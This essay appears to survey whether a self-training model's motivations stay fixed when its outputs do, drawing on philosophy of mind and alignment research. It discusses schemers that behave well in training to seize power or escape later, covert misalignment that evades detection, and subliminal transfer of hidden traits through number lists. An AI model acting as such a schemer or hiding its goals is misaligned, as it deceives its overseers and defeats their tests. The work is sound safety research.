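V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions. I is how much information the model's input contains about which setting it is in, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Guaranteeing that V is at most one percentage point requires I to be no more than 0.00005 nats. Excluding a difference as small as the 1 in 100,000 of the earlier example requires I to be no more than 0.00000000005 nats, which no realistic test could achieve. A model can receive clues about its setting and ignore them, so exceeding these limits isn't evidence of a hidden difference.

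### Predicting an agent in a new setting

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how well an observer can predict an agent's unseen behavior from the behavior already seen, under favorable assumptions. The agent has a model of cause and effect, and always makes the decision that this model predicts will bring the most utility. It is also "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer watches it. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results, including the utility.

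One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has learned exactly how often each works. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40 percent of patients naturally have the better of two levels. A works for all of those patients and B for half of them. The hospital now wants to use the AI for people who take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to the better level. Which treatment will the AI choose?

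The observer knows the results for the 40 percent who were already at that level. The data don't show how the other 60 percent would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure, or how the AI believes they would respond. The AI may therefore expect A to work for between 40 and 100 percent of all patients, and B for between 20 and 80 percent. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit all the data equally well. In one, A works for 80 percent of the new patients and B for 20 percent. In the other, A works for 40 percent and B for 80 percent.

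If 90 percent of the original patients had already been at the better level, and the results at that level had been the same, the ranges would have been 90 to 100 percent for A and 45 to 55 percent for B. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose A. Predictions generally improve when the new situation was common in the old data, or when the observer has seen the agent succeed in several environments. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

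In self-training, two generations of the medical AI could agree on every tested patient but have these two different causal models. They would treat the new patients in opposite ways despite having the same goal, so even a large difference in behavior outside the tests needn't come from a change in motivation.

This doesn't conflict with the proof by Richens and colleagues that a capable agent's choices reveal its world model. In their proof, the experimenter can give the agent many different goals in one environment and see how it pursues each, while the hospital sees the AI pursue only one.

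The limits widen as the assumptions become more realistic. In the original example, the AI's estimate of A's advantage over B lies between −0.4 and 0.8. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment may be off by up to 0.1, the range becomes −0.55 to 0.88. For an AI that has learned to pursue its own notion of health, which is met at least 90 percent of the time when the official measure indicates health, Bellot and colleagues find a range of −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer assumes nothing about how the AI's real goal relates to the official one, the range is −1 to 1, so the observer learns nothing about the choice from the behavior. Predictions from behavior thus depend on an assumption about the agent's goal, but the tests were meant to establish that goal.

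### Good behavior as a means to something else

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the possibility that a model performs well in training in order to gain power later, and calls such models schemers. If performing well is a good way to gain power, almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to do it. Far fewer goals would make it perform well for other reasons. Carlsmith estimated a 25 percent chance of scheming in a goal-directed model somewhat above human level that understood its situation, assuming that developers used the standard training methods of the time. This is a personal judgment, and Carlsmith also gives reasons to think scheming is less likely. For example, schemers have to spend effort on strategic reasoning that other models can skip, and training may penalize that extra effort.

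In *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, a section of the same work, Carlsmith considers the idea that such a model, if it exists, would keep the same goals once its behavior became stable. In the strict version, the model's goals "crystallize" once it starts to perform well for strategic reasons. Because the model is already trying to do what training rewards, further training would improve only its skills and leave its goals unchanged. If this were right, stable good behavior would come with stable motivations, though not necessarily good ones.

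Carlsmith doubts this view, partly because goals and skills may not be separate. In one thought experiment, an altruist agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. The altruist might come to love neat stacks and feel disgust at crooked ones, and by the end might no longer care much about the original cause. The same habits of attention and feeling could serve as both skills and values, in which case training couldn't improve one without altering the other.

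Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with another doubt, that a schemer's goal might drift during training. Suppose a model behaves well in training because it wants to escape one day and make paperclips. If it wanted to make staples instead, it would behave just as well, for the same strategic reason. The goal then makes no difference to performance, so nothing in training holds it in place. Small random changes, or a training rule that favors smaller weights, could shift it from paperclips to staples without any visible sign.

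Floating would also undermine the reason for scheming. A paperclip maximizer that expects to become a staple maximizer won't get more paperclips by behaving well. But the staple maximizer would be in the same position, and if it stopped behaving well too, training would not push the paperclip maximizer to become one. The paperclip maximizer could then safely go on scheming. So could the staple maximizer, and since both would then behave well, the paperclip maximizer's goal could float again. Carlsmith doesn't resolve this circle, but guesses that a model that knew its goal would float wouldn't scheme at all.

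In a looser version of the hypothesis, goals change somewhat but not enough to matter. A model that wants paperclips may be willing to empower a successor that wants blue paperclips. That might be enough for a scheming model to keep scheming, but its motivations wouldn't stay fixed.

Carlsmith is discussing training that rewards performance on tasks. In an unfiltered self-training loop, the only target is the previous generation's text, so a schemer "performs well" by writing as it did before. If the loop continues from the current weights, a goal that never affects the text can change without training correcting it. If each generation starts again from the base model, a hidden goal has to be passed on through the text or arise anew each time. Carlsmith raises a similar problem for a model that can't escape and relies on a later model to do so. Its goal may survive its own training, but the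 later model must end up with the same goal.

### The counting argument and its reply

Floating explains how a hidden goal could change, but not why a good one would turn bad. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine an argument that it would. They compare an aligned model, one with the goals its developers intended, to a warm pot in a cold room. Heat concentrated in a pot is a very specific arrangement, and random motion spreads the heat out. Alignment is also specific, so one might expect repeated random changes to destroy it.

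The obvious reply is that developers notice ordinary misalignment and correct it. A model that drifts for long must therefore become misaligned while still appearing aligned, and that is also a very specific state. Why should random change lead from one specific state to another? The counting argument answers that there are many more states of the second kind. Clymer and colleagues break it down into three claims:

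- Covertly misaligned models occupy a far larger region of the space of possible weights than aligned models do.
- Paths connect the two regions along which the model's training score stays good.
- After enough training steps, a model tends to end up in the larger region, wherever it started.

As far as Clymer and colleagues know, nobody has tested these claims. The third claim is doubtful as a general rule. Many more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than succeed on both, yet trained networks usually generalize. Training evidently favors some solutions over others, and a count that ignores this bias can be badly wrong. A defender can answer that counting is still a reasonable starting point as long as nobody knows whether training favors honest models or covert ones. That would justify taking the possibility of a covert model seriously, but not expecting one.

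The third claim also requires changes to add up over many steps, as they can in an accumulating loop. In a resetting loop, each generation moves only a short distance from the base model, so the size of a distant region hardly matters.

Clymer and colleagues find mixed evidence for the drift hypothesis. Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo a model's safety training, which is a kind of drift, but one visible in the model's behavior. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from 2025, had no training in honesty or harmlessness, yet its written reasoning was mostly benign. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for the language-model agents of the time, but leave the question open for more capable ones. None of this evidence comes from self-training loops.

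They also simulated a population of 10,000 agents. At each step some aligned agents became misaligned, each with its own probability, and the simulation replaced those whose misalignment was detectable. The aligned share fell only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, because selection removed the agents that drifted fastest and left the steadier ones. When few agents were steady at the start, much more undetectable misalignment built up before the drift slowed.

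### If every output stays fixed

Most of these arguments require only that measured behavior be fixed. The rare harmful answer, the agent that looks for guardrails and the medical AI's choice for new patients all involve inputs that nobody has tried. If the whole output distribution stays the same from one generation to the next, so do the model's responses to these inputs, though testers may still not know what those responses are.

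The counting argument also fails. A covertly misaligned model is dangerous because it would do harm given the right opportunity, and the distribution includes an input that presents that opportunity. A model that drifted from alignment to covert misalignment would respond to that input differently, so its outputs would not have been fixed.

For the same reason, there is much less room for a schemer's goal to vary without changing its behavior. If an input convinced the model that it had escaped and nobody could stop it, a paperclip maximizer would act differently from a staple maximizer. The goal can vary without changing behavior only if the model never believes any such input, like the fearful promise-keeper who always suspects that someone will find out. In that case, its goal would never affect what it does on any input.

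Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still holds, since they already assume that the observer knows the entire policy. But it isn't clear that their reversed pairs always differ in motivation. A network that scores each option and picks the highest makes the same choices as one that reverses the sign of every score and picks the lowest. Most people would see only a change of notation, as with the doubled and halved weights. The loyal and the fearful promise-keeper are a better case for this view, because they act for different reasons.

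## The view that motivations are nothing beyond dispositions to behave

Some philosophers think that wanting something consists in being disposed to act in certain ways. In their view, if the loyal and the fearful promise-keeper would act alike in every possible situation, there is no difference left between them, even though they seem to differ. A model that keeps all its dispositions would likewise keep all its motivations.

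### Desire as a disposition

A disposition is how a system would behave in a given circumstance, whether or not the circumstance occurs. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. In *Inquiry* (1984), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined desire and belief as dispositions. To desire something, he proposed, is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true.

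A single act fits many combinations of belief and desire. Someone who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that many dispositionalists therefore hold that neither belief nor desire can be defined without the other.

Eric Schwitzgebel's "A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief" (2002) includes dispositions to feel as well as to behave. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge is disposed to say so, to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, and to feel surprised if she finds none. Schwitzgebel calls such a list of dispositions a stereotype, and holds that a person believes something if she fits its stereotype closely enough. On his account, if she fits only half of the stereotype, there is no yes-or-no answer to whether she has the belief.

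### Desire as the best interpretation

Daniel Dennett argues that one could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits or its program, but that either method would take far too long. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and then work out its best move. Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance. Byrne's *Interpretivism* quotes Dennett's boldest statement of the view, that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behavior this strategy reliably predicts.

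Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, responds to the worry that this view makes desires sound like a useful fiction. He argues that a pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description than a full listing. One example is a picture of 900 dots in alternating black and white blocks, with a few dots flipped at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and naming the exceptions takes far fewer, since ten bits are enough to pick out one dot in 900.

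Dennett imagines a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. Someone who knows the rule can predict the grid perfectly by calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. If they realize that the grid is playing chess, they can make much the same prediction with far less calculation by working out White's best move, though with some risk of error. For Dennett, the player's goals are real because attributing them makes prediction so much easier, whether or not any part of the grid contains a statement of them.

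In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what Karl believes and wants. He answered with a set of constraints, under which the right interpretation makes Karl's behavior reasonable given his beliefs and desires, and gives him roughly the beliefs and desires that someone with his life history ought to have. If such constraints are part of what having a goal means, then a reversed goal combined with reversed judgment is no longer a serious alternative to the interpretation that the chess player wants to win.

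Byrne points out that Lewis and Dennett are answering different questions. Lewis was asking how the facts about Karl settle what he wants, regardless of whether an observer could find out. Those facts include Karl's entire physical makeup, so a follower of Lewis could treat differences inside Karl's head as relevant to what he wants, even if they never affected his behavior.

### What follows for a model with fixed outputs

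The argument from fixed outputs to fixed motivations has three premises:

1. Two systems in the same surroundings can't differ in motivation unless they differ in some disposition to behave.
2. A model's output distribution contains all its dispositions to behave.
3. At an output fixed point, each generation has the same output distribution as the one before.

On this view, each generation has the same motivations as the one before, even if its weights have changed. A model that would not seize power on any input therefore has no hidden wish to do so.

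Byrne calls the first premise "supervenient behaviourism" and distinguishes it from the claim that an ideal interpreter would always discover what someone believes. Byrne attacks that claim with several counterexamples, such as a believer who emits rays that confuse anyone trying to interpret him. These counterexamples don't affect the first premise, because a person can have dispositions that no interpreter would read correctly.

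The second premise is plausible for dispositions to act, since a language model acts only by producing output. It is less plausible for Schwitzgebel's longer list, which also includes dispositions to feel and think. If a model has feelings, the output distribution doesn't include them. Dispositions to think are an intermediate case. *AI Wellbeing* describes language agents, programs built around a language model, that consider their goals when deciding whether to attend to something new. The output distribution covers this when the agent does it in writing, but not when attention shifts only inside the network's layers.

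The premises also make it harder to imagine the two promise-keepers as language models. People can keep their reasons to themselves, but a model's outputs include its written reasoning and its answers to any question about why it acted. If one model were loyal and the other fearful, both would have to produce the same explanations with the same probabilities, whatever they were asked.

### Pain that never shows

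Hilary Putnam's "Brains and Behavior" (1963) contains the best-known objection to the first premise. Putnam imagines a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain as keenly as anyone but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out, because they think it shameful. They will still say calmly that something hurts. He then imagines "super-super-spartans", who deny being in pain and pretend not to know what the word means. If such people are possible, someone can be in pain without any of the usual dispositions to show it.

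Dispositionalists have two main replies. One is that the super-super-spartans still have dispositions that reveal their pain, because they would scream if they stopped believing in their code. Putnam's defenders can add to the story that nothing the super-super-spartans could see or hear would shake that belief. Then only brain surgery would make them scream, and it is unclear whether what a person would do after brain surgery is one of her present dispositions.

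The other reply is that motives are unlike pain. It is easy to imagine pain that never shows in behavior, because pain hurts whether or not it shows. It is much harder to make sense of a desire that would not lead its owner to act under any circumstances. One can therefore accept Putnam's conclusion about pain and still hold that desires are dispositions.

But the super-spartans also show how a motive could be active without affecting behavior. Each of them has an urge to cry out and a stronger urge to keep quiet. Similarly, a network might have one part that pushes toward some action and another that cancels the push on every input. It could then produce exactly the same outputs as a network with neither part. Someone who examined the first network's internals would probably say that it has two opposing motives that cancel out, while a strict dispositionalist has to say that it has neither.

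### The lookup table

Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) argues against the view with the opposite case, in which intelligent behavior has nothing like thought behind it. Block imagines a machine that must hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could fit into that time. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with that sentence and types the next line. When the judge replies, it looks for one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine can talk as well as its programmers can, but Block concludes that it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list.

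The same construction works for any language model with a maximum input length. A table that lists the probability of each output for every possible input has exactly the model's output distribution. If motivations are only dispositions to behave, the table has the same motivations as the model.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that nobody could build such a table, because storing GPT-3's outputs for all possible inputs would take many more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real system that behaves this well must therefore be calculating its answers somehow. This is a fair point about what good behavior is evidence of, but Block's argument only requires that the table be possible in principle, since the claim at issue is about what motivations are.

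Someone who holds Dennett's view could instead accept the conclusion. Describing the table's answers in terms of goals would shorten the description as much as it does for the model, so by the test in *Real Patterns* the goals are equally real in both, though many people will find it hard to believe that a list has goals.

A more cautious reply keeps the dispositions and adds a condition on what is inside. Byrne discusses a similar case from Christopher Peacocke, in which a computer on Mars controls the movements of a human body without a brain, using a vast list of what a typical person would do in each circumstance. Peacocke denies that the body has any beliefs or desires. Byrne finds this debatable, and suspects that it seems plausible largely because the computer is so far away. If the computer were small enough to fit in the skull, Byrne argues, our opinion of the body's mental life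 ought to be the same. But Byrne also allows an interpreter to consider facts about what is inside and to refuse to attribute a mind to a hollow shell.

With that extra condition, Block's machine is no longer a problem for the argument about fixed points. Two successive generations of a self-training loop are both neural networks, usually with the same layers in the same arrangement, so either both meet the condition or neither does, unless the condition concerns details that could change between generations.

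### Goals as internal states

Representationalists, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, hold that a desire is an internal state that represents an outcome and, together with the agent's beliefs, causes actions likely to bring that outcome about. On this view, different internal states can cause the same behavior. A loyal person and a fearful person may both keep a promise, the first because of a state that represents her friend's interests and the second because of a state that represents getting caught, and an investigator could in principle find either state.

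People usually explain actions by naming an internal cause. Saying that a model helps because it is disposed to help seems to repeat the observation, whereas saying that a certain internal state made it help names a cause. Dennett disputes this contrast with the example of a "Free Lunch" sign, which will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. One can test this by changing the words on the sign or the color of the letters. On his view, the right level at which to explain the crowd is what passers-by come to believe, even if the belief is a different physical state in each of them.

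*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives an example that is awkward for representationalists. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line of attack for another. Yet it may choose every move by searching through possible continuations, with no internal state that represents discovered attacks. The tendency is real, and an opponent can learn to expect it, but it has no single cause inside the program.

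The two sides disagree less about safety than this dispute suggests. *From personas to intentions* argues that models may pass behavioral tests while keeping misaligned drives, and proposes a search for the underlying structures. But in its worst case, the drives affect behavior in rare, critical situations. A drive that would affect behavior in some situation is also a disposition, so a dispositionalist can share the worry. The two sides disagree only about a drive that would not affect behavior in any situation.

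Researchers typically match an internal representation or circuit to an everyday category such as belief or desire. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider these matches too fragile to settle what a model wants, and argue for grounding interpretability in behavior. A representationalist can agree that we need behavior to learn what an internal state does and still insist that the desire is that state.

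### Applying the view to language models

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) uses interpretationism to address a puzzle about names. A language model can invent a name for something new and go on to use it, whereas a photocopier only passes on words that already have a meaning. The puzzle is how the new name comes to refer to anything. It has a simple solution if the model has intentions, and interpretationists can say that the model does if that hypothesis explains its behavior well. On their view, no particular internal state has to correspond to each intention, because patterns in the behavior as a whole are enough. Lederman and Mahowald stress that even very simple creatures could have beliefs and desires in this sense, and that having them implies nothing about consciousness.

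In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both interpretationism and representationalism, and argue that language models have internal representations by the standards of several philosophical theories. Internal representations are not enough for either tradition, because beliefs and desires must also dispose their owner to act. Goldstein and Levinstein reach only a tentative verdict on whether a model's outputs are stable enough across situations to be explained as the pursuit of goals.

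*Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes an experiment that casts doubt on stability. Language models report preferences when offered pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved, and the experiment tested whether they would also work for the outcomes they said they preferred. The models changed the quality of their writing when the prompt urged them to try harder, gave them a role to play or hinted that the task was harmful, but not when better work would have brought about an outcome they had claimed to prefer. On a dispositional account, reporting a preference is only one item in the stereotype for desire, and these models lacked another important one, the disposition to work for what they say they prefer.

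David Chalmers avoids the question of whether language models have real desires by attributing "quasi-desires" to them in the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system has quasi-desires, roughly, if its behavior can be interpreted as though it had desires. Fixed outputs fix quasi-desires by definition, and someone who cares only about what a model will do may need nothing more. Chalmers also argues that the quasi-desires belong to an entity tied to a single conversation and its memory. If so, a fixed point fixes the motivations of a great many such entities, and those motivations may differ from one entity to another.

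### When no fact decides between two motives

The previous section described cases of underdetermination, where the evidence fits several explanations. Interpretationists think that sometimes no further fact determines which explanation is correct. This idea comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, Quine claimed that no fact settles what a speaker means, rather than that the meaning is hard to discover.

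Dennett extends this to motives with a story about two observers, Brown and Jones, who each interpret a woman named Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires and predict most of her behavior, but they sometimes disagree, even about whether she will take her own life. Each is right in some of these cases and treats the rest as noise, and neither can find a pattern in the failures that would improve the interpretation. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real and that no deeper fact makes one of them the truth about Ella. Lewis, by contrast, thought that if two very different interpretations ever satisfied all the known constraints perfectly, that would show that some constraint was still missing.

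*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* sides with Dennett. It defines a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does. Several attributions may predict this equally well, in which case perhaps none of them is the true one. For example, if someone who has forgotten a keycard says that it is at home, there may be no answer to whether she believes it is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface.

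It can also be unclear whether a language model believes something or is only pretending to. The same researchers told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept to this under ordinary questioning and gave it up only when given convincing evidence or prompts designed to break through its instructions. The researchers infer that the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. An instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which counts against the alternative that Gemini was only following instructions. In other scenarios, where Gemini played characters such as a secret agent, telling it to stop roleplaying almost always worked. The researchers decided between belief and pretense by asking what Gemini would do under different conditions, as a dispositionalist would recommend. They allow that there may be nothing left to decide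 between two attributions if every such test comes out the same for both.

Indeterminacy does not weaken the argument from fixed outputs. If two interpretations fit one generation equally well, they also fit the next equally well, provided it has the same output distribution. Byrne makes the corresponding point that whatever is indeterminate about one person is also indeterminate about a physically identical person in identical surroundings.

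### Which dispositions count

The argument depends on what "all dispositions" includes. On the narrowest reading, it includes only the model's answers to inputs that someone has tested. Steady measured behavior would then guarantee steady motivations, but motivations would be useless for predicting anything new. This reading also gets ordinary cases wrong. Byrne describes a walker who notices a rabbit in the grass, shows no sign of it, and soon forgets. The walker did believe there was a rabbit, because he would have said so if he had met a hunter on the path. Dispositionalists need to count what someone would have done in situations that never arose, so none of them should accept the narrowest reading.

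A more natural reading of this view covers the model's answers to all possible inputs. On that reading, an exact fixed point in the outputs fixes every motivation, including any that would appear only in a situation nobody has thought to test. However, testers can't confirm that a model has reached such a point.

If a new generation answers differently on only a handful of inputs, the most compact description of its goals will probably stay the same, because Dennett's interpretations tolerate noise. But as Ella's case shows, the best available interpretation can still be wrong about the decision that matters most. An approximate fixed point may therefore not be enough for a developer who worries about one catastrophic action. The developer needs the outputs to be stable on the inputs that would lead to that action, whether or not the best summary of the other outputs changes.

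The widest reading adds how the model would change under further training. There is some reason to include this, since of two honest people, one might become a swindler after a week among swindlers and the other only after many years, and most people would say the second is more committed to honesty. But everything in a conversation with a language model is part of its input, so the previous reading already covers how it responds to persuasion. Further training alters the weights themselves, which is closer to the surgery on the super-super-spartan. The possibility of such a change hardly counts as a disposition of the model, just as glass has no disposition to become a lens merely because a craftsman can grind it into one.

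The choice matters most for the network whose two motives cancel. If only its answers count, it has the same motivations as a network with neither motive. If its response to training also counts, the two networks may differ, because a little training could weaken the motive that does the canceling and let the other affect the answers. Block's table would differ from both networks, since changing one row of a table leaves the other rows unchanged, while changing a network's answer to one input usually changes its answers to similar inputs.

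A weight fixed point also fixes the model's dispositions to change under further training, as long as the training procedure stays the same. An output fixed point fixes them only where it also fixes the weights, as it nearly does in a loop that returns to the same base model each time. In a loop that continues from the current weights, an output fixed point guarantees only that another round of training on the model's own text will leave its outputs unchanged. Training on anything else could still reveal a difference between two models with the same outputs, if only because they can learn at different speeds.

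## How much depends on the weights a student starts from

How a model responds to further training depends on its weights, which depend partly on where its training began. A student can acquire traits of its teacher that its training text never mentions if both started from the same base model. A student that starts from different weights can learn to match its teacher's outputs while keeping traces of abilities the teacher never had.

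### Owls and number lists

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Cloud and colleagues described a teacher model that passed on its preference for owls through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) and several other later papers explain the procedure. Researchers give one copy of a language model, the teacher, a preference for owls through fine-tuning or an instruction. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards any answer that contains anything else. The researchers then fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it names the owl far more often than before.

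The effect can be very large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with cats, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights. The original model chose cats in 3.1 percent of its answers, and the student of a teacher that preferred cats chose them in 91.1 percent. A control student, trained on number lists from a teacher with no such preference, chose cats in 2.9 percent, so training on numbers alone was not enough to cause the change.

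*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues looked for a hidden code in the lists and found none. Such a code might have a teacher that loves cats write more nines, because cats are said to have nine lives. A model that read hundreds or thousands of the lists in its prompt, without training on them, could not name the teacher's favorite animal. Shuffling the numbers also eliminated the effect.

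Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count the letters in words then answered ordinary instructions. A student trained on those answers became better at counting letters. A control student, trained on answers from a model without that training, stayed at the original accuracy of 26.6 percent.

### Why imitation pulls a student toward its teacher

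The usual explanation relies on the teacher and the student having recently been the same model. Let Δ be the list of differences between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J be the table of derivatives of each logit with respect to each weight, on the training inputs. If Δ is small, the teacher's logits on those inputs differ from the student's by about JΔ.

Training reduces this gap in small steps. The loss function determines how hard each logit is pushed, which amounts to multiplying the gap by a matrix H. Gradient descent then converts the push on the logits into a change of the weights, which amounts to multiplying by Jᵀ, the same table with its rows and columns exchanged. With a learning rate η, the result is

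student's step = η JᵀHJΔ

To see whether this step leads toward the teacher, multiply it by Δ, entry by entry, and add up the products. The sum is positive if the step leads toward the teacher and negative if it leads away. It equals

η (JΔ)ᵀH(JΔ)

If the loss is the squared difference in logits, this is η times the sum of the squared gaps, up to a constant. If the loss is KL divergence, it is η times the variance of the gaps, with each token weighted by its probability. Neither can be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives the version for squared differences, in which H drops out.

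A model with only two weights, u and v, shows how a preference could pass from a teacher to a student through lists of numbers. Suppose the model's number lists depend only on the sum u + v, and its liking for owls only on u. Someone creates a teacher by raising u by 1, which also raises the sum by 1. To match the teacher's lists, a student that starts from the original weights has to raise the sum by 1 too. Gradient descent does this by raising u and v by 0.5 each. The student's lists now match the teacher's exactly, and it has acquired half of the teacher's liking for owls.

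A student can move toward the teacher's weights without moving toward its traits. If the liking for owls depended on u − 2v, the teacher's liking would rise by 1, but the student's would fall by 0.5. The theorem of Cloud and colleagues therefore needs another assumption, which *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) identifies as a single step of gradient descent. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small step, Δ points in the direction in which the trait grows fastest. To a first approximation, a student's step then can't weaken the trait unless it leads away from the teacher.

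Real teachers and students take thousands of steps, and J changes along the way. Li and colleagues tested a longer run using a small network that classified handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits, and the student then learned to copy only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise. A student with the teacher's starting weights classified 75 percent of real digits correctly, though it had never trained on one. A student with different starting weights got 9.5 percent right, about the same as guessing. The first student's individual steps were noisy, but on the whole they kept improving its digit recognition.

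The approximation gets worse as the teacher moves further from the common starting point. Zhang and Chen trained teachers at different learning rates and found that students at first improved as their teachers moved further and learned more. Beyond a certain distance the students got worse, because many different weight changes could then produce similar outputs.

The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Most developers use Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately, which can turn the overall step away from the teacher. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that subliminal learning in language models requires such an optimizer. Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect with plain gradient descent, using a much higher learning rate.

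Transfer also depends on which weights the student can change. In most of these experiments, the student trains only a small set of added weights (a low-rank adapter) while the original weights stay frozen. When Tang and colleagues let a small model change all its weights, training with Adam produced no transfer at any of eight learning rates, while plain gradient descent produced some. Other researchers have found transfer in students that could change all their weights under other conditions, such as with much more data, so transfer doesn't strictly require an adapter.

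### What the imitation step leaves out

If part of Δ has no effect on the outputs for the training inputs, multiplying it by J gives zero, so it contributes nothing to the step. In the two-weight model, the student ends with both weights raised by 0.5, while the teacher has u raised by 1 and v unchanged. The remaining difference doesn't affect the sum, so training on more number lists will never remove it.

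Tang and colleagues found a real example while checking how some published models had been trained. Those models have spare rows in the table that stores a list of numbers for each token. No token in the training text uses these rows, so training on the text doesn't change them. After 143,000 training steps, the rows had shrunk but still pointed in almost exactly their original direction. They shrank because of weight decay, a common training rule that pulls all weights toward zero.

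A student can fail to pick up even an obvious behavior if that behavior doesn't show in the outputs the student copies. Zhang and Chen trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and clothing, then trained a teacher further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the network as it was before the swap and copied only the teacher's digit outputs, on pictures of digits. In a very narrow, fully connected network, the student confused trousers and sandals about 41 percent as often as its teacher did. In two convolutional networks, which process small patches of an image, the student hardly confused them at all. Zhang and Chen also estimated how much of the relevant change in the teacher's weights showed in its digit outputs. The estimate was 11 percent for the narrow network, almost zero for the convolutional ones, and 73 percent for a simulated quantum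 circuit, whose student copied the confusion almost completely.

Since a student receives only part of Δ, the trait it acquires may differ from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colors, cities and animals, and measured how much more likely each possible answer became in the students. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75 percent of 900 cases, another answer, often a closely related one, gained more than the teacher's preferred answer. The students often copied the trait inexactly even though each started from the same weights as its teacher, which is the best condition for subliminal learning.

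### Whether shared starting weights are necessary

Tang and colleagues show that transfer between models does not require shared starting weights, at least for language models. Many researchers had concluded that it did, after Cloud and colleagues found little transfer between independently trained models. Li and colleagues call shared starting weights "a strict prerequisite", and Hadley and Gultepe also treat them as required.

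The researchers worked mainly with Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, and its close relatives. These relatives differ from it in their random starting weights, the order of their training text, or both. The researchers fine-tuned teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, then had them write lists of numbers. Each student was a fresh copy of either the model the teacher started from or a relative, and it trained on 10,000 of these lists. Control students trained on lists from models without the preference. The researchers repeated this thousands of times with different training settings. They did the same with OLMo, a family of models with about a billion weights, but varied the collection of training text instead of its order.

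The table shows the share of students that assigned the animal a higher probability than every control student for the same pair of models, and the median gain among those students in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Pythia: share | Pythia: median gain | OLMo: share | OLMo: median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different text or order | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
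| Different starting weights, same text or order | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Even in the last row, the transfer is far too common to be chance. For Pythia, 5,010 students beat all their controls. If the lists had made no difference, that number would have been below about 590 in 95 percent of cases. Preferences also passed between Pythia models of different sizes, and between Pythia and OLMo.

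"Starting weights" in this table means the random weights from which the developers first trained each model. Only the students in the top row also shared their weights with the teacher's original model when they began to learn from the lists. Models in the second row started out identical, but long training on different or differently ordered text had since moved them apart. The large drop from the first row to the second fits the derivation, which assumes that Δ is small when imitation begins. One of the team's retrained models had the same random starting weights as Pythia-160M and was trained on the same text in the same order, but on different hardware, where small rounding differences could build up. Transfer between it and the original was only about as strong as in the second row, which also fits the derivation.

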